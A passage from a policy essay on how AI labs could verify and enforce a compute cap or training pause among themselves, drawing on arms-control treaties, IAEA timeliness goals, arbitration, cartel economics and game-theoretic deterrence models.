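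The council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. The article on inspections doesn't exclude a suspected country from the vote, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of the Convention's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. An agreement between labs should probably copy this rule and deny the accused lab a vote.

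Searching vehicles could stop a country from driving its chips away, but it wouldn't stop anyone from deleting files. If labs sent their job logs straight to an outside system, even an inspection a week later could show what the chips had been doing.

If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the offending country give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, countries may sabotage or destroy the hardware. Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines will persuade countries to wait for a ruling before acting on their own.

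### What companies could use instead

Companies can't impose sanctions or bomb data centres, but they can agree by contract to send disputes to arbitration, in which privately chosen judges make a binding decision. The labs could choose arbitrators in advance who understood AI training and had signed confidentiality agreements, and the hearings would be private. Courts in most countries enforce such decisions. Arbitration can also be fast. Under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules, an emergency arbitrator should normally decide within 15 days of receiving the file. Arbitrators have limited power over companies that haven't signed the contract, so the labs' cloud providers should sign it too.

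Collecting a penalty could be harder. US courts generally refuse to enforce a contract penalty meant to punish a breach rather than cover a reasonable estimate of the loss, and nobody knows how to estimate the loss from a secret training run. Each lab could place a deposit with a third party so that nobody would have to collect the money later, although a lab could still challenge the forfeiture in court. A deposit of $5 billion would be a tenth of what OpenAI's president said the company would spend on compute in 2026, and about 23 times the cost of renting 50,000 chips for 90 days in the earlier example. It might still be too small if the secret model was worth much more.

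Taking away the benefit of a breach may work better than a fine. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-app company, to delete face-recognition models it had developed with improperly obtained photos. A contract could likewise require a lab to delete or lock away a forbidden model, though evaluators would have to check for copies and for smaller models trained on its outputs.

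A graded scale might look like this:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Missing or late records | A short deadline, then weekly reports |
| Small overrun that the lab admits | Twice the excess comes off its next compute allowance |
| Large or repeated breach | The lab loses part of its deposit, locks away the model and accepts continuous monitoring |
| Deliberate concealment | The lab loses its whole deposit, and the others may suspend their own obligations |

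A regulator wouldn't need a lab's consent to investigate, but it can enforce only the law, so legislators would have to adopt the labs' rules or require the labs to follow them. A regulator may also be slow, as California's investigation of OpenAI suggests. Labs could use arbitration for urgent decisions and leave deliberate fraud to the regulator. None of these contracts would help if a court found that the agreement itself violated antitrust law.

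### Small repeated breaches

If labs forgive small breaches, a lab might commit one every month and call each an accident. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty faced this problem because nobody can predict a nuclear explosion's exact yield. Under what became known as the "whoops" clause, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year. A country could have used up its allowance on purpose, but the clause limited how often it could do so.

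Labs could also overlook a few alarms a year, say up to three, and respond only if there are more. With the earlier rates and independent months, an honest lab has about a 3% chance of setting off four or more alarms in a year. A lab that cheats in four months of the year has a 67% chance, and one that cheats every month is almost certain to do so.

These figures hold only if monitors detect small breaches as easily as large ones, which is unlikely. A lab could keep each overrun so small that it rarely set off an alarm. Verifiers would be more likely to notice if they compared a whole year's declared compute with that year's measurements. Twelve monthly overruns of 2% add up to nearly a quarter of a monthly allowance, and random errors partly cancel over a year while deliberate overruns accumulate. A constant error, like the one in the US formula for Soviet tests, would also accumulate, so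 an honest lab with badly calibrated meters could appear to be cheating repeatedly.

Deducting twice the excess from a lab's next allowance would also discourage small breaches, without anyone having to prove intent. A lab that went 2% over a cap of 10^26 FLOP would gain 2 × 10^24 FLOP, but if the verifiers noticed, it would lose 4 × 10^24 from its next allowance. On average, it would lose compute if they noticed more than half of such overruns.

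## Detection delay and the payoff from cheating

Deducting compute from a lab's next allowance hurts the lab only if it still needs that allowance when the others discover the breach. A lab that had secretly trained a model good enough to speed up all its later research might decide the breach was worth the deduction. The others would have to discover such a breach early enough to stop the lab from benefiting. US officials used much the same test for nuclear treaties, and a recent economic model applies it to AI.

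### How soon is soon enough?

During the arms talks of the 1970s, the US government called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if officials were highly confident of detecting any militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the danger. Woolf (2011) explains in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* that the Reagan administration considered this standard too lax, because even Soviet violations of no military importance would harm the United States politically if the Soviet Union seemed to break treaties at will. The administration therefore asked for "effective verification", which also covered breaches that needed only a political response.

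The two standards were much alike in practice. In 1988 Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan, testified to the Senate about the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles. He had "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union couldn't deploy a militarily meaningful force for any length of time without the United States getting some sign of it. According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), William Colby, a former CIA director, conceded that the Soviets could hide one or several missiles, but not an effective force.

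By this standard, some agreements need no verification. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 contained no verification measures, and Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, saw no need for them. The United States planned to cut its weapons whatever Russia did. Likewise, a lab that would delay a model anyway doesn't need to know whether its rivals are delaying theirs.

Nitze didn't say how many missiles made a meaningful force or how many weeks the United States needed to respond, but the IAEA sets numerical standards for both quantity and time. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which someone could make one bomb, and its timeliness goals for detection depend on how quickly someone could turn the material into a bomb.

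| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Labs could set similar goals. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the significant quantity might be 10^26 FLOP of undeclared training. At 35% utilisation, 50,000 H100s would take 66 days to do this, and a million would take just over three days. A lab with a million chips serving customers is more like a state with separated plutonium than a state with low-enriched uranium, because it could start the forbidden work the same day. But it would still need time to test the finished model and put it to use, so the other labs might have longer than three days to respond.

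### What happens after detection

Early detection doesn't help if nobody acts on it. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a cheater only if the cheater expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. He considered four consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military steps to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and steps that go further. In a January 1961 article, "After Detection — What?", he warned that "detecting violations is not enough" (quoted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2009).

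If one lab breaks a pause and the others respond only by resuming training, their response is restoration. If they resume in time, the cheater ends up about where it would have been with no agreement. Taking the cheater's deposit as well would go beyond restoration.

Many US analysts doubted that their government would respond to Soviet cheating. According to Woolf, they thought it lacked either the military means or the political will, so no amount of monitoring would make the treaties worthwhile. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* made this argument shortly before the treaty was signed. It claimed that the Soviet Union had kept the gains from its earlier violations because the United States had never reacted effectively, and it called for penalties to be written into the treaty.

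The INF Treaty later ran into this problem. Its on-site inspections ended in May 2001, as planned. From 2013 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile, but meetings on the issue made little progress because Russia denied it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). By 2018 the press was reporting that Russia had begun to deploy the missile. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019 (*The Foreign Service Journal*, 2020), about six years after it first raised the issue.

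In 2014 the Carnegie Endowment suggested that the United States improve its detection and tracking of cruise missiles in Eastern Europe. This would have preserved the treaty while helping to deny Russia the benefit of its violation. Labs could prepare a similar response in advance, such as a larger compute allowance for every lab that had complied.

### Gan's model

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an unreviewed working paper from November, calculates how much monitoring it takes to deter cheating when the other parties need time to respond. In its main example, two countries agree to pause capability research while continuing safety research. The follower is six months behind the leader. Each country can comply or secretly advance, which leads to four possible payoffs.

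| What happens | Payoff to the country | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | C | 2.5 |
| It secretly advances and the other doesn't respond in time | T | 3.2 |
| Both race | R | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | S | 0.6 |

To get these values, Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and that strategic control is worth another 4. The countries share control equally unless one of them breaks out, meaning that it advances without a timely response. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both comply, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The first three payoffs are therefore

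C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5.

Now suppose that monitoring exposes a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month, and that the other country has w months to respond. The chance of no finding in that time is e^(−mw), so the chance of catching the breach in time is 1 − e^(−mw). If that happens, the other country restarts its own programme and both get R. Otherwise the cheater gets T. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

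C ≥ e^(−mw) × T + [1 − e^(−mw)] × R

Solving this for m gives

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w

In the example, T − R is 2.2 and C − R is 1.5, and the logarithm of 2.2/1.5 is about 0.383. With a window of 12 months, m has to be at least 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. At that rate, the chance of catching a breach in time is only 32%.

A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to cancel the expected gain from cheating, because a cheater has more to lose than to gain. If the other country catches the cheater in time, the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 2.5, a loss of 1.5. If the cheating succeeds, the cheater gains only 0.7. The expected loss (0.32 × 1.5) and the expected gain (0.68 × 0.7) are both about 0.48.

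A larger prize would require much better monitoring. If T were 10 instead of 3.2, the chance of timely detection would have to be 83%.

If monitoring were just strong enough to deter a breach, a country that cheated anyway, perhaps because it underestimated the monitoring, would succeed 68% of the time. The 32% chance of detection falls short of Nitze's "high confidence". To cut the chance of a successful breach to 10%, the countries would need 0.19 findings a month, six times as many as deterrence requires.

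### Why the window shrinks

In the model, the follower catches up through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for learning from the leader's advances. Diffusion slows as the gap closes because there is less left to learn, so the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap even though the leader has stopped.

The capability gap stays the same during a pause, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A follower that starts cheating after 24 months can therefore do its own research four times as fast as at the start of the pause. Diffusion doesn't speed up with compute, so the window shrinks by about half rather than three-quarters.

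Monitoring costs each country 27 × m in the example. The table shows the least monitoring that deters cheating at different times.

| Months into the pause | Response window, months | Findings needed per month | Cost of monitoring | Payoff after this cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

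A country that refuses the agreement gets the racing payoff of 1.0, so it won't spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, which buys 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months, and the window is shorter than that after month 18.9. More monitoring would still deter cheating after that, but it would require spending more than 1.5. The agreement therefore fails even though nobody has cheated and the follower is still just as far behind.

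The date is sensitive to the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes complying safer. In Gan's simulation, it lowers the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third, so both countries have more to lose if the agreement ends.

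A fixed deadline for detection would also become too long as the pause goes on. Suppose the parties aim to find any breach within a year, and the follower starts cheating in month 12. If the parties detect this ten months later, they've met their goal, but the follower overtook the leader after 8.61 months of cheating. They could shorten the deadline over time or plan to restart earlier. They could also stop adding chips, which would keep the window from shrinking. Purchase records would help to check that they had stopped.

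### How much to trust the numbers

The deterrence formula is easy to check by hand, but the payoffs are invented. Gan acknowledges that there is no evidence for what values to assign to survival and control. The window figures come from a simulation based partly on a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to help with the algebra and write the code, and says he checked its output.

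The model also assumes that every finding is true and public. Suppose instead there is a 30% chance that a false alarm ends the agreement and starts a race. Complying would then be worth 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 1.0, or 2.05. If T and R stayed the same, deterrence would need about 0.062 findings a month, but the countries would pay for only 0.039, so the agreement would fail on the first day. More sensitive monitoring could make this worse if it raised more false alarms.

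The threat to restart also has to be believable. In the example, a country that discovers a breach gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so it restarts. But racing is much more dangerous in Gan's own simulation, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start of the pause, compared with 2.3% if both comply for 36 months. At those risks, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than join a race, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. At the example's monitoring cost, the agreement works only from then until month 10.4.

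Overtaking the leader also probably wouldn't be decisive. If the follower cheated from the start and the leader waited the full 36 months, the follower would pull ahead. But in the simulation, the leader would restart and still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The payoff of 3.2 therefore makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it before the leader recovered.

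Finally, Gan analyses each review date separately. Countries that expected the agreement to fail in month 19 might start cheating earlier, while those that expected to keep dealing with each other might have more reason to comply.

### Companies of nearly equal strength

Gan's follower is far weaker than any major lab's closest rival. Its own research is only as fast as the leader's would be if the leader kept just 1.7% of its compute. Among the five labs whose compute Epoch AI has estimated, the largest had less than three times as much as the smallest at the end of 2025.

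The window is much shorter when the rivals are more alike.

| Rivals | Window at the start, months | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Six months apart, with diffusion providing 41% of the follower's initial progress | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Six months apart, with equal compute and no diffusion | 4.4 | Never works |
| Equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
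| Equal, and a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | Never works |

If two labs are equally capable, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead. The other lab still has time to respond if the cheater needs a larger lead to gain a lasting advantage. Nobody knows how large that lead must be, but whether an agreement can work largely depends on it.

Rivals six months apart with equal compute need 2.7 times as much monitoring at the start as the countries in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, the shortest workable window would be 3.45 months, and they could at least begin an agreement.

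If arbitration and restarting took two months of a 4.4-month window, verifiers would have only 2.4 months to find the breach. In 2026, some incidents inside labs took up to about four months to become public.

Audits would be much more useful if they came at random times, so that a lab couldn't fit a breach between them. With one visit every six months on average, the chance of at least one within 4.4 months is 1 − e^(−4.4/6), or 52%. If each visit has a 60% chance of exposing the breach, the chance of catching it in time is about 36%, which would be enough to deter it with Gan's payoffs.

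Those payoffs could be different for a company. The public would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, so a lab might give that harm too little weight. If a lab ignored catastrophe entirely and Gan's other assumptions stayed the same, C would be 2.8, T would be 4.2 and R would be 2.2. The chance of timely detection needed to deter the lab from cheating would rise from 32% to 70%.

Companies can also agree on penalties that go beyond restarting. Suppose a lab loses a deposit worth F if the others catch it in time. Its payoff is then R − F, and the chance of timely detection has to be at least

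1 − (C − R + F)/(T − R + F)

With the original payoffs and F = 1, this is 22% instead of 32%. In Gan's model, detecting a breach after the window has closed is worthless, but a contract could still require the lab to forfeit its deposit then. If every breach were eventually detected, a penalty of 0.7 would cancel the cheater's gain even without timely detection. This would work if cheating brought a modest commercial advantage, but a lab whose secret model had put it far ahead might not care about losing the money.

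### The cost of being watched

The monitoring cost in Gan's model includes only the resources spent on monitoring, which for labs may be small compared with their spending on compute. A lab could lose much more from the secrets that monitoring exposes.

Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. A country might therefore reject an agreement it would gladly keep, because proving its compliance would reveal too much to its rival.

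US officials and senators have worried about both sides of this problem. In July 1992 the Senate Intelligence Committee held a closed hearing on START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The hearing covered the treaty's implications for security and counterintelligence. According to Woolf, when the Senate considered New START in 2010, some people questioned whether the treaty would give the United States enough information about Russia's forces, while others questioned whether it would give Russia too much information about America's.

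If the secrets each country lost through monitoring were worth as much as the resources it spent, the total cost of monitoring in Gan's example would double, and the agreement would never work. A leading lab would probably lose more than its rivals, because it has more secrets worth learning. The agreement needs both parties' consent, so the leader could refuse even if the follower were willing to pay for much more monitoring.

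Leaked secrets could also help a cheater catch up. In Gan's simulation, halving diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Inspections that spread the leader's methods would shorten it. The chance of timely detection depends on m × w, so if closer monitoring raised m by 20% but shortened w by 20%, the product would fall by 4%, making timely detection slightly less likely.

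Sending the information to a neutral body instead of a rival would reduce this risk, as would collecting less of it. Woolf points out that the information needed to verify a treaty may be narrower than what an intelligence agency would want. To check a pause on pretraining, for example, evaluators need to know whether any job trained a new model, but not which of the lab's experiments worked.

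## How the number of labs changes the deterrent value of detection

Gan's calculation covers two parties, but an agreement between frontier labs would probably have more. Five labs signed the White House Accord, for example. Adding a lab can make cheating more profitable and increases the number of false alarms, but it also adds another rival who can watch for breaches.

### How long a breach can stay hidden

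Suppose a lab earns C a month while everyone complies. If it cheats, it earns D a month until the others find out L months later and punish it, after which it earns P a month, where D > C > P. The lab values next month's earnings at a fraction δ of this month's, so earnings t months away are multiplied by δ^t.

Complying forever is worth C/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth

D × (1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) + P × δ^L/(1 − δ)

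Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating when

δ^L ≥ (D − C)/(D − P)

The number of labs isn't in this formula, so it matters only if it changes the payoffs. The effect is largest when the winner takes all. In that case, n equal labs share a prize while they comply, a cheater takes the whole prize until the others find out, and competition then leaves everyone with nothing. C is D/n and P is zero, so the condition becomes

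δ^L ≥ 1 − 1/n

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) gives the same condition for a cartel that discovers cheating after one period. Each member of a larger cartel gets a smaller share of the profit, so it loses less if the cartel collapses.

The table shows the longest lag at which complying still pays.

| Labs | δ = 0.90 a month | δ = 0.97 a month | δ = 0.99 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
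| 2 | 6.6 months | 23 months | 69 months |
| 3 | 3.8 months | 13 months | 40 months |
| 5 | 2.1 months | 7.3 months | 22 months |
| 10 | 1.0 month | 3.5 months | 10 months |

At δ = 0.97, a lab values earnings a year away at 69% of the same earnings today. That discount seems steep for a large company, but δ also covers the chance that the agreement ends for some unrelated reason, such as a new law. Some incidents inside labs in 2026 took about four months to become public. At δ = 0.97, detection after four months would deter cheating among five labs but not among ten.

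These limits depend heavily on the assumption that a cheater takes everything. In the earlier cartel example, a month of joint restraint was worth 10 to each lab, a month of cheating 15 and a month of racing 4. With those payoffs and δ = 0.97, the longest tolerable lag is about 26 months for any number of labs.

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, explains why the gain from cheating might grow with the number of rivals. He studied sellers who agree on a high price and then secretly offer discounts. A seller can't see its rivals' discounts and notices only that it is losing customers, some of whom would have left anyway. Stigler calculated how much business a cheater could take from each rival before that rival became suspicious. With 100 buyers, 95% of whom normally stay with their supplier, a cheater could take a little over 4% of an average seller's sales from each rival, whether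 there are three sellers or 20. Its total gain is therefore about 9% of an average seller's sales with three sellers and 38% with ten.

Stigler also suggests that a cartel that detects cheating slowly can set its price only a little above the competitive one, so that members gain less by cheating. Labs could likewise agree on a milder limit. If it reduced the value of joint restraint from 10 to 8 and the value of cheating from 15 to 10, the longest tolerable lag would rise from 26 months to 36.

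### More labs, more false alarms

Suppose monitors have a 2% chance of wrongly accusing each lab in any quarter, and their errors are independent. Over two years, the chance of at least one false alarm among n labs is 1 − 0.98^(8n).

If any alarm ends the agreement, honest labs expect it to end sooner, so they have less to lose by cheating. This has the same effect as lowering δ. The chance that a month passes without a false alarm is 0.98^(n/3), and the limits in the last column are calculated with δ multiplied by this chance, still for the winner-takes-all case with δ = 0.97.

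| Labs | Chance of a false alarm in two years | Longest lag without false alarms | Longest lag if any alarm ends the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 23 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 38% | 13 months | 8.0 months |
| 5 | 55% | 7.3 months | 3.5 months |
| 6 | 62% | 6.0 months | 2.6 months |
| 10 | 80% | 3.5 months | 1.1 months |

Inspecting a lab before punishing it would undo most of this damage. If inspectors cleared the accused lab after nine out of ten false alarms, the chance that an error ended a six-lab agreement within two years would fall from 62% to 9%. The longest tolerable lag would rise from 2.6 months to 5.3.

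The table assumes that a single body monitors each lab. If six labs each monitored the other five separately, there would be 30 monitoring arrangements. If each had a 2% error rate and any lab could end the agreement, the chance of a false alarm in two years would be 99%. The true figure would be lower because the errors would often have the same cause, such as a misleading satellite image. Still, the extra errors are another reason to have a neutral body announce each alarm.

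### Who cheated, and who pays to find out

Suppose an anonymous tipster proves that one member of an agreement has trained a forbidden model, but doesn't say which. If there are two labs, the honest one knows that the other did it. If there are five, an honest lab with no other evidence would give each of the others a 25% chance of being the violator. By the thresholds in the earlier example, that justifies a question but not an inspection. With 12 labs, the chance is 9%, which is too low even for a question.

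The cartel in Green and Porter's model avoids this problem by punishing all its members together. With five labs, however, that would make four honest labs race because one cheated. A neutral body could instead question every lab, or check them all in random order.

The evidence may also be spread among the labs. One might hear that a rival has moved its pretraining engineers to a new project, another that a cloud company has suddenly run out of chips, and a third that the same rival has stopped testing its models with outsiders. Suppose the signals are independent, and each is three times as common in breaches as in innocent cases. If the chance of a breach was 5% beforehand, a lab with one signal would raise its estimate to 14%. A lab with all three would raise it to 59%, which is enough for an inspection.

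In Stigler's example with ten sellers, none of the nine rivals loses enough business to become suspicious. If they pooled their sales records, they would see that the cheater had won about four extra customers, compared with the half a customer it would normally gain by chance. Ten labs would need 45 channels to compare evidence in pairs, and lawyers might object to most of them. If the labs all reported to one body, they would need ten channels.

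Each lab would also like the others to pay for monitoring. Suppose a team that watches one lab costs $10 million a year and is worth $6 million to each of the other labs. With five labs, the team is worth $24 million in total, but no lab would pay for it alone. If the agreement required the labs to split the cost of five teams equally, one watching each lab, each lab would pay $10 million and get $24 million of benefit. With two labs and two teams, each would pay $10 million and get $6 million of benefit. More labs can therefore make monitoring better value, as long as no lab can refuse to pay.

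### More observers

The lag table treats L as fixed, but additional labs could also shorten it. Suppose a breach comes to light at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. In the winner-takes-all case with δ = 0.97, complying pays when

m ≥ 0.030 × (n − 1)

With two labs, deterrence requires one finding every 33 months on average, and with five it requires one every eight months, because the temptation to cheat grows with the number of labs. But a cheater has n − 1 rivals. If each rival finds breaches independently and shares what it finds, the extra observers exactly offset the extra temptation, so each rival needs only one finding every 33 months, however many labs there are.

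They wouldn't do so if all the labs bought the same satellite images, relied on each other to do the work, or kept their findings to themselves.

Having several independent observers can also reduce false alarms. Suppose each observer has a 40% chance of noticing a breach in a quarter and a 2% chance of a false alarm. In a two-lab agreement, the only observer is the other lab. In a six-lab agreement, five labs watch each member, and they could agree to raise an alarm only when at least two of them detect a breach. They would then catch 66% of breaches and wrongly accuse any given lab in 0.4% of quarters. Over two years, the six-lab agreement would have a 17% chance of a false alarm, compared with 28% for the two-lab agreement.

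Staff who change jobs may tell their new employer about a breach. If 500 people know about a secret 90-day run and 10% of them leave each year, about 12 will leave during the run. The more labs have signed the agreement, the more likely these people are to join one of them. If all 12 joined one, and each had a 5% chance of telling the new employer, the chance that at least one would tell would be 46%. Confidentiality agreements might forbid such disclosures unless the labs made an exception.

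More labs could also make each breach less valuable. A small secret advance can put one of two equal labs in first place, but among many labs it might only move a lab from eighth place to seventh, which would probably be worth much less.

### Evidence from cartels and experiments

Cartels with many members do exist, but they usually have help from a third party or an industry association. Connor (2011) found that cartels supported by a third party averaged 15.5 members (median 11), while those with no known third party averaged 4.7 (median 4). Levenstein and Suslow likewise report that successful cartels in industries with many firms almost always rely on industry associations.

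These associations can do much the same job for cartels as a neutral body could do for labs. According to Levenstein and Suslow, successful cartels invest in joint sales agencies or in regular reports to each other or to third parties, which they much prefer to punishing cheaters with price wars. The evidence doesn't prove that the associations made the cartels succeed, since firms that were already co-operating may have found it easier to form an association.

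In the studies that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed, cartels lasted a median of five to six years, although many collapsed within one. The studies cover only discovered cartels, and prosecutors chose some of the samples.

Cartels broke down less often from cheating than from new competitors entering the market or members failing to agree on new terms when conditions changed. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, a study of how long cartels last, found that cartels with a plan for handling changes in demand were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheating were significantly more likely to. Retaliation may have destroyed some of these cartels, or they may have retaliated because they were already failing. Either way, labs would be wise to agree in advance on how to adjust a compute cap as chips and training methods improve.

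Laboratory experiments show a sharper effect of numbers. In a typical one, each participant plays a firm and chooses how much to produce, and a larger total lowers the price for everyone. *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) compared groups of two to five firms. Pairs sometimes colluded by holding back production to keep the price high. Groups of three tended to produce as much as economists predict for firms that each pursue their own profit. Groups of four or five never colluded, and typically produced at least that much.

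Oechssler, Roomets and Roth gave players more practice by extending the game to 1,200 periods. Pairs of firms gradually learned to collude, but none of the four-firm groups did so permanently.

In most of these experiments, participants had few of the tools that labs could use. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* summarises later studies that found more collusion in smaller groups, mainly when participants couldn't communicate or punish each other. So the experiments suggest that four or five labs are unlikely to restrain themselves without an explicit agreement. They are much weaker evidence of how labs would behave with a written agreement, shared monitoring and penalties.

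### Two models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what labs might do with no agreement. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A larger μ makes skill more important relative to skimping on safety. The teams' enmity, e, is how much each would mind if another team succeeded.

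If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. This table uses that formula and the ones for better-informed teams, with e = 0.5.

| What teams know | Cutting corners matters a lot (μ = 1): two teams | Five teams | Skill matters more (μ = 5): two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
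| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak than with fewer.

A more dangerous race could strengthen deterrence, because it lowers P, the payoff after the agreement collapses. If P fell from 4 to 1 in the earlier example, the longest tolerable lag would rise from 26 months to 34. This works only if labs would suffer enough of the harm from a disaster themselves and believe that the others would race.

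The table also suggests that monitoring could increase the risk if it reveals labs' capabilities to each other. When skill matters more, letting five teams see each other's capabilities raises the risk from 1.3% to 22%. The neutral body proposed earlier would avoid much of this danger by reporting only its verdicts. But the model doesn't include monitoring or penalties, so it can't show whether the benefits of monitoring would outweigh this risk.

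*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a later model that includes detection. N teams go through many rounds of development, sharing a market worth b in each round. Safe teams pay a cost c, while unsafe teams work s times as fast. The first to finish wins a large prize. In each round, unsafe teams have some chance of being found out, in which case they earn nothing from the market that round. Teams tend to copy the strategies that have earned the most.

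In a long race, the market matters more than the final prize, and detection works. One strategy in the model is to work safely until another team doesn't. With the values b = 6 and c = 1, which Han and colleagues use for larger groups, their formula implies that this strategy beats constant corner-cutting, even if corner-cutting is almost never disastrous, when the chance of being found out each round is at least

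N × c/b

The required chance of detection is 33% with two teams and 83% with five. It rises because the teams divide a fixed market while each still pays the full cost of safety. If the market grew as teams joined, adding teams wouldn't necessarily make detection less effective.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had language models play a version of this race in groups of two to five. Unsafe choices didn't rise or fall steadily with the number of players, and the patterns differed from model to model. Some models could recite the rules but miscalculated the payoffs, so these results are weak evidence of how companies would behave.

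### Unequal labs

When labs differ in size, the winner-takes-all condition for a lab with share x of the joint benefit becomes δ^L ≥ 1 − x. The lab with the smallest share has the least to lose, so it is the hardest to deter.

Suppose the five labs in Epoch AI's estimates shared the benefit in proportion to their compute at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI would get about 10% and OpenAI 28%. At δ = 0.97, SpaceXAI would comply only if the others could detect a breach within 3.6 months, while OpenAI would comply even if detection took 11 months. With equal shares, the limit for all five was 7.3 months.

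However, a small lab probably couldn't take the whole prize. If the most SpaceXAI could gain by cheating were a share as large as OpenAI's, its limit would be 15 months. Small labs are therefore hardest to deter when a modest amount of compute is enough to overtake everyone.

Labs may also differ in patience. If four labs have a δ of 0.97 but the fifth has a δ of 0.90, perhaps because it is running out of money, it will be tempted to cheat unless the others can catch it within 2.1 months. Economists call such a firm a maverick. The others could offer it a larger compute allowance, which would give it more to lose.

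A large lab can help or harm an agreement. Levenstein and Suslow cite research in which one large firm enforces a cartel, but note that the other firms may be too small to discipline it. If the largest lab broke a pause, its rivals might have little to threaten it with.

Races might even be safer when some teams have many more connections than others. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated populations of 100 to 1,024 teams. Far fewer teams cut corners when a few had many connections and most had few, and influencing a minority could change the behaviour of the rest. But the frontier labs all compete with each other directly, which resembles the simulations that connected every team to every other and found no such benefit.

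Differences in lab size don't change the chance of a false alarm if monitors are equally likely to make a mistake about each lab. But monitors may well make more mistakes about large labs, which have more chips and more unexplained activity.

### Labs outside the agreement

A lab that hasn't signed can train whatever it likes in public, so better detection doesn't deter it. No Chinese lab signed the White House Accord, for example. If outsiders reduced the members' future earnings by 2% a month, the effect would again be like lowering δ. With five members, the longest tolerable lag would fall from 7.3 months to 4.4.

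Levenstein and Suslow observe that a cartel's risk of facing new competitors grows with time. A pause could have the same problem, because it gives outsiders time to catch up. Members could agree to resume training if an outsider passed a stated capability level, so that they wouldn't mistake a legitimate restart for cheating.

Companies outside the agreement also make it harder to identify a cheater. If satellite images reveal an undeclared data centre, it may belong to a company that never promised to declare anything. A member could even pay an outsider to do a forbidden training run and then license the model. The agreement should therefore treat any training run as a member's own if the member paid for it or gets a model from it.

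### Breaches that no later punishment can undo

All the limits on detection lag assume that the other labs can still punish a cheater once they find out. If a secret run gave a lab a permanent lead in 90 days, the other labs would have to detect the run before it ended.

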